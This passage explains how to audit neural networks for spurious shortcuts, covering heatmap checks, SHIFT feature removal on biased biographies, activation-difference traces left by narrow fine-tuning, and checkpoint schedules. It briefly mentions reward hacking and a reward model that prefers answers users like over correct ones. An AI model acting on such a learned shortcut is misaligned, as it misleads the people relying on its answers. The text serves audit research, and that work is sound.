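where each I is 1 if the pixel's value matches and 0 if it does not. C is therefore 1 only when all three values match. The designers know exactly which pixels affect the answer, so they can compare a heatmap with the truth. One popular method, DeepSHAP, highlighted the correct pixels but marked some as evidence for the answer and others as evidence against it, even when they were close together and similar in colour.

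They also made a version that responds unpredictably to colours outside its design, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs. Tests that altered pixels and measured the change in output became unreliable on this version. Audits that blank out a suspected shortcut have the same problem, since accuracy could drop because the network relied on the shortcut or only because it had never seen a blank patch. Replacing the feature with a familiar one, for example a lake with a forest, avoids some of this ambiguity.

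### Removing features by hand

If the shortcut matches the label in every training example, there is no minority group, so early mistakes cannot reveal one. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a method for this case called SHIFT. A person looks through a language model's sparse-autoencoder features and decides which of them the task should not depend on:

1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy.
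2. Inspect each one, using the texts that activate it and the words it promotes.
3. Set the features that seem irrelevant to the task to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still at zero.

For step 1, let m be the loss on an example and a the activity of a feature. The feature's effect is the change in loss when its activity becomes zero:

effect of a = m(with a = 0) − m ≈ −a · ∂m/∂a

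The approximation on the right lets the researchers estimate the effects of many features at once instead of removing them one at a time.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested SHIFT on short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Of the 67 features that mattered most in Pythia, they judged 55 irrelevant to profession. In Gemma, they rejected 43 of 46.

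| Classifier | Pythia, accuracy | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, accuracy | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| After removing features | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

After feature removal and retraining, both classifiers were almost as good as those trained on balanced data, although neither had been trained on biographies of female professors or male nurses. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect. In Gemma, the removal also took away information the classifier needed, but retraining restored the accuracy without bringing back the bias.

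The task is too easy to show that SHIFT can separate more abstract features because, as critics pointed out, single words are enough to solve it. Removing only the ten rejected features in Pythia's embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined words, gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, close to the result of removing all 55. A classifier trained on biographies with pronouns and gendered titles deleted did even better without any autoencoder, reaching 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on its worst group.

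To delete words, the auditor must already know that gender is the shortcut, whereas an auditor using SHIFT could discover it during the inspection. Testing this advantage properly would require a shortcut that nobody could find by reading a list of words. For example, a reward model (a model that scores responses for training) might prefer answers users like to correct answers. SHIFT would miss a shortcut that the autoencoder failed to represent as a recognisable feature.

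An audit may also need to remove a model's reliance on a feature without removing its ability to recognise that feature. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, by Shan and Mueller, tested this with race and gender in Gemma-2-9B. Removing autoencoder features chosen for their effect on the output reduced stereotypes about professions, but the model could still recognise the demographic associations of names. A probe for gender might therefore score just as well after the model has stopped relying on gender.

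### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

An auditor who has the model from before and after fine-tuning can compare the two. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows how much this can reveal when the fine-tuning data cover a single subject. The researchers ran both models on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

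δⱼ = average of ( hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before )

where hⱼ is the middle layer's activation at token j. They then translated δ into the words it most resembled, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model was writing.

The words included "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, and "stocks" and "investments" for one trained on risky financial advice. Adding the difference to the activations made the models write about these subjects in response to unrelated prompts.

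The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been trained to do. With access to the activation differences, it was more than twice as good as agents that could only prompt the models at identifying the general purpose, and more than 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

The traces probably come from overfitting to whatever all the training examples have in common. Removing the difference from the activations made the models do worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, but sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well.

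This is a problem for audit research, because researchers often use narrow fine-tuning to build test models with a known flaw. An audit method may find the flaw only because the training left an unusually obvious trace. A shortcut learned during broad training may leave no comparable trace, because the examples have less in common. Success on narrowly trained models is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on ordinary ones. The trace also shows what the training data were about, but not necessarily which feature the model relies on for a decision.

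### Choosing the checkpoints

If the network learns the shortcut first, the auditor needs a checkpoint from the period when the network classifies nearly all of the majority correctly and most of the minority incorrectly. Saving the network at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on guarantees at least one such checkpoint if the period's last step is at least twice its first. For example, a period from step 500 to step 3,000 includes the checkpoints at steps 512, 1,024 and 2,048. The auditor can then search the mistakes or the output clusters for something the examples share. If only the finished network is available, an unusually low prediction depth on many examples can be a warning sign, as it was for the chest drains.

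When a network learns the core feature first, its early mistakes are mostly on examples where that feature is hard to recognise, such as a bird half hidden by a branch. An auditor could mistake these examples for a minority group. The network may later start using the spurious feature for these hard examples, or it may never use it. The final checkpoint is therefore the most informative, provided the auditor tests it on data where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. If the network does rely on the spurious feature, earlier checkpoints can show when it started to.

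If the network learns the shortcut and the core feature together, no single checkpoint isolates the shortcut. The auditor has to measure reliance on each feature at several checkpoints, using balanced data, which requires already having a candidate shortcut. If only the finished network is available, retraining its last layer can still show whether the activations encode the core feature.

To find a shortcut that appears late, such as a reward hack, an audit needs checkpoints up to the end of training, because a model with no sign of the shortcut at step 100 may have learned it by step 500. The onset varies between runs, so an earlier run is only a rough guide to when to look. The most useful checkpoints to compare are the last one without the behaviour and the first one with it. Differences in their activations might show what changed, although the traces may be fainter than those of narrow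 fine-tuning.

Auditors rarely know the order in advance, so they need a schedule that covers all of these cases. In a run of 100,000 steps, they could save 38 copies of the network, at step 0, at every power of two up to 4,096, every 4,096 steps after that, and at the end. At least one copy will then fall within any period that lasts at least 4,096 steps, and within any shorter one that starts by step 4,096 and lasts until at least twice its starting step. For a language model, the copy from just before fine-tuning is especially important because many lasting features form early in pretraining, so it may already contain both the core feature and the shortcut.
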